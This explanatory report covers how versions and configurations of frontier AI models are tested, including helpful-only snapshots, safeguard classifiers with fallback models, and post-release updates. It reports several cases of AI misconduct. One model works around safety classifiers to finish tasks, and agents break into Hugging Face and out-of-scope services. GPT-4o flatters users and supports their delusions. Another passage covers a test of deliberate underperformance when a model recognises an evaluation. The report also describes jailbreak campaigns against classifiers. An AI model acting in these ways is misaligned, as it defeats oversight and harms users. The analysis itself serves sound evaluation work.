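LMArena let a few companies test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, and nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one customers could use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, but they checked the effect of publishing only the best score with experiments and simulations as well as LMArena's records.

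Choosing the best of many scores raises the published figure even if no variant is better than another. Suppose 27 equally good variants each receive a rating with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. On the usual Elo scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53 per cent of comparisons. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

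### How helpful-only versions work

A developer can make a helpful-only version by running post-training without the examples and rewards that teach refusal, or by fine-tuning a model that already refuses so that it complies. The first method may leave fewer traces of refusal, but the resulting model has a different training history from the release. The second starts from a model closer to the release, but fine-tuning may leave some refusals in place or damage other skills. The developer may also make the helpful-only version from an earlier checkpoint, so experts can start work before the final model exists.

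A helpful-only version gives testers an advantage over most attackers. Someone who wants harmful help from the released Larch must first get around its refusals, and the awkward prompts this requires can make the answers worse. Testers with the helpful-only version can ask directly, so developers treat its results as an upper estimate of ability.

Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 to see whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on this kind of test, scoring within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy to measure further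 gains and because its targets were simulated people. A high score from a helpful-only version also doesn't show how well the released product would resist misuse. Measuring that requires tests of the whole system with its classifiers switched on.

The upper estimate is reliable only if the testing is thorough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses the effect of the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry. A poor harness can hide an ability just as a refusal can, and so can too little computation. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling a score that is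 still rising a lower estimate. A helpful-only Larch tested with the smaller budget could therefore look weaker than the released Larch does when an attacker uses a larger budget.

A model could also underperform on purpose, and training it without refusals would not necessarily prevent that. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to it that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are some evidence that the model does not underperform on purpose, but weaker evidence if it knew its honesty was being tested.

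Finally, a helpful-only version may lack skills or habits that the release has. For example, training the final model to be careful could make it better at noticing errors in its own plans, which would make its help more useful. The upper estimate assumes that the release has gained no such skills or habits.

### The biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 draws on results from different versions of the model in one assessment, which covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of the testing.

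| Test | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by biology and chemistry experts | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot | Median rating of 2 out of 4 from the biologists; no expert rated it the equal of a world-leading specialist |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 level that Anthropic considers notable |
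| Automated tests on designing new biological sequences | Final Mythos 5.1 | Used in judging the higher threshold |

The helpful-only snapshot still refused, or did worse than it could have, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic had seen the same in Mythos 5 and believed that it did not significantly affect the conclusions. This is probably right for the lower threshold, because Anthropic already treats the model as having reached it and applies the matching safeguards, so slightly higher scores would not change the conclusion.

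Leftover refusals matter more when a score is just below a threshold. If a model scores 0.78 overall but gets zero on 4 per cent of the tasks because it refused them, its average on the rest is 0.78/0.96, or about 0.81, so a threshold of 0.80 would lie between the two scores. OpenAI's playbook therefore asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected, which is more useful than reporting "a small fraction".

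The snapshot's other flaws are directly relevant to the higher threshold. Red teamers found overly optimistic plans, scale errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. The snapshot rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these flaws in the final Mythos 5.1 too, but said they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher threshold partly because of weak original thinking, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration. If the released model has these weaknesses to a lesser degree than the stand-in, it is closer to the threshold than the red teaming suggests. The automated tests on the final version reduce this concern, but they cover particular tasks in sequence design and cannot show how well a model advises an expert on a whole project. A short round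 of red teaming that compared the final version with the stand-in, using vetted experts and the same scenarios, would test this more directly.

Anthropic called the snapshot "representative" of the final model, but the expert ratings alone cannot establish this. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 as helpful as Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few experts and such different ratings, even a large difference between two versions could easily go unnoticed.

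### What "no meaningful difference" requires

The Mythos 5.1 card also makes a smaller claim of equivalence, between two versions of a virology test with images. Anthropic had updated the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic did not consider these changes meaningful for its judgment of the models' capabilities, which is reasonable because all four scores are far above the experts' average of 0.221. But the models' ranking reversed, so a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 on this test is weak evidence that one model is better.

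It is also weak evidence that two models are equal, because a test can fail to find a difference simply by being too small. Suppose Larch's developer runs 400 harmful prompts on a near-final checkpoint and another 400 on the release. The checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 8 of them, or 2 per cent, and the release to 12, or 3 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with new prompts, is

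√(0.02 × 0.98/400 + 0.03 × 0.97/400) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 1 point, from about −1.2 to +3.2 points. Because it includes zero, a report might call the difference "not statistically significant". Yet the release could be slightly safer than the checkpoint, or its failure rate could be more than twice as high. The test shows neither equality nor harm. Even if the true rates were exactly 2 and 3 per cent, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about 15 per cent of the time.

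To show that the release is not meaningfully worse, the developer must first choose a margin, the smallest worsening that would matter. A margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 additional harmful answers per million harmful requests. The developer then checks whether the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin. In a one-sided 5 per cent test, they do if the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. A release that is worse by the full margin would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time.

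The test also needs enough prompts to give a good release a fair chance of passing. If both versions truly fail at rate *p* and the margin is Δ, the number of prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ².

The value 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on wrong passes, and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of a correct pass. With *p* = 0.02 and Δ = 0.01, *n* is about 2,400, six times as many prompts as in the first test.

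| True failure rate of both versions | Worsening to rule out | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | About 2,400 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | About 9,700 |
| 10% | 1 point | About 11,100 |

With 2,400 prompts each, a checkpoint with 48 failures and a release with 55 would just meet the standard, because the upper limit would be 0.98 points. The developer could then say it had ruled out a worsening of one point on prompts like these, but not that the two versions were identical.

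Running the same prompts on both versions can reduce the number needed. If each version fails on 2 per cent of prompts, and half of those failures are on prompts that both versions fail, about 1,240 prompts are enough. Near-duplicate prompts increase the number needed, because a model that answers one wording will often answer the others. A set of 2,400 prompts made by rewording 50 questions may provide little more information than the original 50.

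Automated tests can reach these numbers in hours, but panels of experts cannot. OpenAI could not have shown by statistics alone that the red-teaming results for near-final o3-mini held for the launched version. In such cases the developer has to combine its knowledge of the training between the two checkpoints with large automated tests on both, and leave a safety margin for what remains unknown.

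### What system cards disclose about the version tested

Developers now tell readers more about which version they tested than OpenAI did for o1. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, and each section identifies the configuration tested. But the card contradicts itself about the tests for catastrophic risks. Its summary states that Anthropic ran all of them on the final snapshot, while its detailed account of the biology tests describes the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The detailed account is more likely to be correct, since it explains why Anthropic used the other version and for which tests, but someone who read only the summary would be misled.

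Readers can also check whether the tested checkpoint is the one that was released. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview of Meta's models, recommends this check for leaderboard results and relies mainly on the results Meta published for the downloadable weights. If a model's weights are not public, outsiders can test the current product but usually cannot obtain the near-final checkpoint behind an earlier result, so they depend on the developer's description.

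In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI proposes that reports by outside evaluators list the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, along with the budget and the checks for refusals and other distortions. Reports should also explain how closely the tested system matches the claim they make about it. The list does not specifically include training the developer did after the test. An outside evaluator often cannot know about that training, so the developer would have to state which checkpoint the evaluator received, what changed before release, and which tests the developer repeated afterwards.

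## One set of weights released with different safeguards

Even when a developer names the exact checkpoint it tested, customers may use that checkpoint behind different safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, also share the same weights.

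The two names cover more than two configurations. At launch, Anthropic planned to offer some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. According to the 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with no safeguards, but vetted customers get a version with only certain safeguards relaxed. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, also runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. A result for "Mythos 5.1" may therefore describe a configuration with fewer safeguards than any customer's version.

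### What happens to a request

When someone asks Fable 5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a probe checks the conversation for cyber misuse, as it does all traffic. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. If it flags the conversation, a classifier, which is itself a language model, checks it too. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. This saves computation because the larger classifier runs only on traffic the probe has flagged.

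Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, then added imitation jailbreaks and attacks from automated red teaming. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because those make large-scale abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on frontier AI development.

What happens after a classifier triggers depends on how the person reached Fable 5:

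| Interface | Response to a flagged request | What the user or developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude website and apps | Claude Opus 4.8 answers automatically | A notice names the model that answered |
| API, default setting | The system blocks the request | The response gives a reason and a category |
| API with automatic fallback turned on | A designated fallback model answers | The response records the fallback |
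| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the developer cannot change this | The session log records the fallback |

The API default matters to developers who build agents, because an agent that works well in tests may stop halfway through a job when the system blocks one step. These developers need to test how their own software handles a block.

Falling back to a weaker model inconveniences users less than a refusal when the classifier flags a harmless session by mistake. These mistakes may far outnumber the attacks it catches, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million Larch sessions are attacks, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of them but also flags 2 per cent of harmless sessions. It flags 99 attacks and 19,998 harmless sessions, so only about 0.5 per cent of the flagged sessions are attacks. Refusing every flagged session would annoy almost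 20,000 harmless users, but a weaker model could still help most of them.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, and said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide for biologists, because Fable 5 handed over most requests related to biology and chemistry.

### Which tests the two configurations can share

Fable 5 should solve mathematics problems about as often as Mythos 5, because the two have the same weights and the classifiers are unlikely to trigger on mathematics. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do, and Fable to learn what the public will experience.

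| Property | Is one run on the weights enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Skills outside the blocked areas | Usually | The same model answers in both configurations |
| Deception and similar tendencies | Mostly | A different model answers after fallback |
| Response to plain harmful requests | No | System prompts and classifiers can change it |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No | Attackers have to get past different safeguards |
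| False positives | No | Each set of classifiers makes its own mistakes |
| Behaviour after fallback | No | It depends on the fallback model and the interface |

Anthropic tested both configurations on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09 per cent of them and Fable 5 to 96.94 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The new classifiers probably made little difference here because they cover only a few of the 16 areas.

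The system prompt of the Claude website had a larger effect. With a near-final version of it, Fable 5's rate of harmless responses rose from 96.94 to 98.51 per cent, which cut its failures by about half. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01 to 0.49 per cent. A developer who uses the API without this prompt should therefore not rely on the website's score. Anthropic also warns that these results apply only as of early June, because it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models.

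If the classifiers send a harmless chemistry question to Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 would have answered better, the user gets a worse answer, but the refusal figures don't include it because neither model refused. Measuring this requires separately counting the harmless requests that fall back to Opus 4.8, and ideally comparing the two models' answers.

### Why Fable 5 scores like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks

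Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at some cyber tasks and only a little better at others:

| Test | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a full working exploit for Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average number of 16 exploitation milestones reached | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| CyberGym: reproducing a known vulnerability on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Fable 5 has the same knowledge as Mythos 5, but classifiers route its cyber work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's cyber performance would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, and published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 in the system card. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

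This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise such work, but they flagged it only after 27 turns on average. In those turns, Fable 5 could have studied the code or planned an attack, which might have given Opus 4.8 a head start. In another set of cyber tests, Anthropic made Fable 5 stop when flagged instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and reported that Fable 5 made no progress. Any head start was therefore probably small, but only a test with fallback switched on would measure what Opus 4.8 could do with it.

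Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. An attacker who gets past them has access to a model as capable as Mythos 5, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 holds only while the classifiers work. Anthropic therefore ran separate jailbreak tests, using tasks that its older models could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed such a task, it was probably because the model refused or a safeguard blocked it, rather than because it lacked the skill.

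In one test, an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 had up to 400 turns per attempt and could rewind the conversation after being blocked. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 per cent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent and Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent.

Human testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 launched.

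Some of the other evidence comes from a public competition that tested Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, behind similar safeguards. About 100,000 attempts produced only two successful jailbreaks, each limited to one task. The classifier was the same as Fable 5's, but Anthropic had to train another probe for Opus 4.8 because a probe reads a particular model's internal activity. In a private competition against Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in both competitions had no API access, so they could not use highly automated attacks.

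Jailbreak results also depend on the version of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, developed an attack against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, again with Opus 4.8 as the target. The adapted attack succeeded in exploiting a Firefox vulnerability. Testing only the earlier version would not have shown how much extra work the launch version required or that the attack would eventually succeed against it.

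### Changing a safeguard without retraining

Fable 5 launched on 9 June with a safeguard against helping rival developers build frontier models. It covered work such as setting up pretraining or designing AI chips. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to send flagged requests to an Opus model. Anthropic also revised the system card, removing a footnote about how the original safeguard affected the model's alignment and noting that the discussion of model welfare concerns applied only to the original safeguard.

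Fable 5's mathematics scores from 9 June were still valid on 11 June because the weights had not changed. Results for AI-development requests were no longer valid, since the same request could have received different treatment on the two days. The model's name stayed the same, so comparing two such results requires the date of each test or a version number for the safeguards.

If a developer relaxes a safeguard, an earlier argument about risk may no longer hold. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. For that task, Fable 5.1 has the full ability of the weights it shares with Mythos 5.1, so the argument for treating Fable 5 as equivalent to Opus 4.8 no longer applies. Evidence from Mythos 5.1 becomes directly relevant to the public version.

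Anthropic also made Fable 5.1's safeguards flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Every such adjustment needs to be tested with both harmless requests and attacks, because a classifier that flags fewer harmless requests may also miss more attacks.

### Auditing the whole system

In its risk assessment, Anthropic describes Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of the behaviour of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If the main model misbehaves at rate *p*, the fallback model at rate *r*, and a share *f* of conversations falls back, the overall rate is roughly

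(1 − *f*)*p* + *fr*.

With *p* = 2 per cent, *r* = 4 per cent and *f* = 5 per cent, the overall rate is only 2.1 per cent, but the rate for a security researcher whose conversations all fall back is 4 per cent.

The formula assumes that each model behaves as it would alone. But a fallback model may take over a conversation partway through, inheriting the other model's plans and perhaps mistakes it does not detect. Testing the two models separately would miss any problems this causes.

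Anthropic examined the effect of fallback in the alignment assessment for version 5.1. It reportedly ran about 720 investigations per model with classifiers and fallback, compared with about 4,100 without them. Some scores reportedly became slightly worse because a less aligned model took over. That would fit the formula, and it means a safeguard against misuse can slightly worsen another aspect of safety.

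For a behaviour that appears in 2 per cent of investigations, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1 percentage point in an audit of 720 investigations and 0.4 points in one of 4,100. The smaller audit could find a serious problem with fallback but could easily miss a modest increase in a rare behaviour.

A model can also react to its safeguards. As with Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model getting around restrictions to finish a task. This time, some cases involved working around safety classifiers, which could not have shown up in a test without classifiers.

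### Effort, parallel computation, tools and prompts

Other settings, such as reasoning effort, change what a model can do without changing its weights or safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). It updated the model on the same day, so comparing ChatGPT before and after that date would mix the effects of the two changes. To measure the slider's effect, a tester would have to run the August model at several settings.

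A higher effort setting usually helps a model on hard problems, but not always. According to a correction by Anthropic, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. A developer looking for the upper limit of a dangerous ability should therefore test several effort settings instead of assuming the highest one gives the highest score.

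In parallel computation, a model makes several attempts at a task at once, then combines them or chooses among them. NeuronFeed reports that GPT-5.5 Pro uses this method with the same weights as GPT-5.5. If the attempts are independent and the system always recognises a correct one, the earlier formula for repeated tests of flawed checkpoints applies, and a model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time reaches 57 per cent with eight attempts. The real gain is usually smaller, because attempts tend to share mistakes and the system may choose the wrong one. The gain is largest where answers are easy to check, such as by running an exploit to see if it works.

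This is why OpenAI's approach to GPT-5's Pro setting, which was to reuse the ordinary model's results, would be risky for cyber skills. If a score of 50 per cent would be alarming, an ordinary score of 10 per cent does not rule out an alarming Pro score on tasks whose answers are easy to check. An ordinary score of 0.1 per cent would leave a much larger margin, since even eight independent attempts, with any correct answer always selected, would raise it only to about 0.8 per cent. Separate Pro tests are most useful where the ordinary score is close enough to a threshold that the extra computation could push it over.

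The same tool can affect two models very differently. When Anthropic let models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A developer that knows how much a tool helped its last model therefore cannot just add the same amount to the new model's score.

Changes in prompting can have small or large effects. On ExploitBench, telling Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average only from 10.44 to 10.75 milestones. Anthropic used the website's system prompt to tell Fable 5 to decline specific advice on doses and combinations of illegal drugs, while still giving information that could save a life. This significantly improved its results on the website. The weights still had the tendency to give such specific advice, and Anthropic planned to correct it through training only in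 future models.

### Specialist versions with restricted access

Instead of giving vetted customers the public model with fewer safeguards, some developers give them a separately trained model. You can't always tell from the name which they have done. OpenAI listed three levels of access for GPT-5.5: the default, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the "most permissive behavior". That description could fit a separately trained model or the same weights with different safeguards.

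The distinction between different safeguards and a different model is clearer for GPT-5.6. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that customers in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for defensive security work, use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol under different system-level safeguards. Customers in Daybreak Red, the tier that also covers offensive work such as penetration testing, can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work, starting from Sol.

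| Version | Weights | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same as Fable 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Same as GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved defenders |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | New, trained from GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | New, trained from GPT-6 Astra | At first, selected Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | New, trained from GPT-5.5 | Approved research organisations |
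| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Probably new | Eligible organisations |

New weights require more testing than new rules, because specialist training can make a model worse at some tasks. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed write-ups. With a limit of 300 turns, Sol did best on ExploitBench, but the gap narrowed at 600, so a test at only one limit would have given a misleading picture of how the two models compare.

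OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, describing it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a task in a test environment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that draws on this incident. The model receives a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into, and any attack on those services counts as a violation.

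GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07 per cent of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. The large drop between the two models is strong evidence of better behaviour in this kind of scenario, but the specialist training may not explain all of it, because the models started from different general models. The further drop to zero is harder to interpret, because at a true rate of 0.07 per cent, a tester would need about 4,300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation.

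OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra as Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. It says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks, but the security lab Irregular found it stronger only on long tasks with many steps and otherwise broadly comparable to Astra, as Riley reports. If Irregular is right, keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public limits the danger only as long as Astra's safeguards also work.

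The biology models show how a developer can reuse results after retraining. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model further from GPT-5.5, and that the two have comparable capabilities and the same safety training outside biology. OpenAI therefore left results from other fields out of the card. This argument is weaker than the one for Fable and Mythos because the weights had changed, and a few automated tests in those fields would have checked it with little effort.

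GPT-Rosalind-6 probably has new weights, since its predecessor did and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a section on data and training. The addendum also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so OpenAI assessed more than biology this time. Since September, OpenAI has offered the Rosalind series to eligible organisations worldwide through its trusted-access programme (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). As more organisations join, mistakes in vetting become more likely, even if the model and its test scores stay the same.

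## Updates to a model after its release

A developer can keep changing a model for as long as people use it, often under the same name. It may train the weights further, rewrite the system prompt, adjust the classifiers or replace the serving software, which runs the weights on chips and turns the results into text. A company that tested Larch in March may be using a different model in June, even if it hasn't changed its own code.

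### What a customer can keep fixed

Software that uses Larch through its API, the interface for other companies' programs, has to specify a model. A dated version, such as "larch-1-2026-03-10", always refers to the same weights. Programmers call choosing a dated version "pinning". The name "larch-1" is an alias, which Larch's developer can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's alias "gpt-4o", for instance, first pointed to a version dated 13 May 2024 and later that year to one dated 6 August.

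Pinning lets a company test the June version while its customers still use the March one, and switch only if the results are good. But a pinned version keeps its faults, including safety faults that have been corrected in the newer version. Pinning is also temporary, because developers eventually retire old versions.

It fixes the weights but not the rest of the configuration:

| What can change | Can a company using the API keep it fixed? |
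|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, with a dated version, until the developer retires it |
| The company's own system prompt, tools and effort setting | Yes |
| The developer's classifiers and fallback rules | Usually not |
| Serving software and chips | No |

A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers can keep all of these fixed, but then it has to provide its own safeguards.

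People who use a consumer app have much less control. They can choose among the models on offer, but the developer decides which version each name refers to. In August 2026, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions at once. ChatGPT switched to a new version, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls them the August and July versions, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is ambiguous without the month.

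### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to make its personality more intuitive and effective. ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user had and supported some users' delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It first explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It then published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

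OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o regularly since its launch in May 2024. For each update, it tried many small changes to post-training separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

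That reward is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer earns more as long as

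0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*,

which holds when *w* is below one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves honesty ahead, so it passes its own test. Two such changes together raise *w* to 0.4, and training now favours flattery. Only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem.

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
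|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those about suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

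None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that research had not produced a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI also had not told its expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on users' approval, which was also a reward in the update's training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would therefore do well on the test.

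OpenAI launched the update because of good trial results, despite a few testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". Blocking every update that a tester doubts would stop many good ones, but a doubt can prompt a quick test. OpenAI could have shown the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared its assessments. A few hundred such pairs would probably have revealed flattery this strong.

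The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI could roll back only because it still had the earlier weights and could serve them to everyone.

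OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It began testing for sycophancy before release and planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

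### GPT-5 before and after October 2025

OpenAI published better measurements for its next big change to ChatGPT's default behaviour. On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated GPT-5 Instant, the default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the one from 15 August. The first six rows of the table below give the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies.

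| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Jailbreaks seeking help with non-violent crime | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Attack planning, with images | 100% | 99.5% |
| Short factual questions: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
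| Short factual questions: hallucinations (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

The first two tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, and OpenAI ran them on that version later. This shows a practical reason to keep old weights. Without them, a developer that writes a new test cannot tell whether an update improved the model's results or the model already performed that well before the update.

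These two tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models had handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. If two models each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, but on different ones, the first model will score zero on a test made from its own failures and the second will get a perfect score. Disallowed answers fell by 90 and 95 per cent on the two new tests, while OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses overall by 65 to 80 per cent, which is still a large gain.

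The losses were small, and some may be due to chance. The factual test has about 4,000 questions, so the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two versions is roughly 2.2 points if the runs are independent. The two-point fall in accuracy is just inside that margin, and the three-point rise in hallucinations is outside it. An update aimed at people in distress may therefore have made the model slightly less reliable about facts, and a tester who repeated only the mental health tests would not have noticed.

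Some of the gains were later partly lost. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which was more conversational. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model beat the August version on every test of disallowed content but did slightly worse than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, and sexual and violent content. The comparison with the October version is the one that matters for users, because they were moving from that version.

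OpenAI also reported early measurements from A/B tests, which suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Such measurements reflect how people use the model in practice, but serious failures are so rare that few appear in a small trial. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly with the old version, and each version handles 50,000 conversations. The old version would have about 5 bad conversations, and a new version that fails twice as often would have about 10. The standard error of the difference is about 3.9, so a gap of 5 could easily arise by chance.

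### The updates of 2026

This weakness of user trials became important again in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June. One of its tests simulates long conversations with users at risk of self-harm and counts how many of the model's messages comply with policy:

| Version | Messages that complied |
|---|---|
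| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
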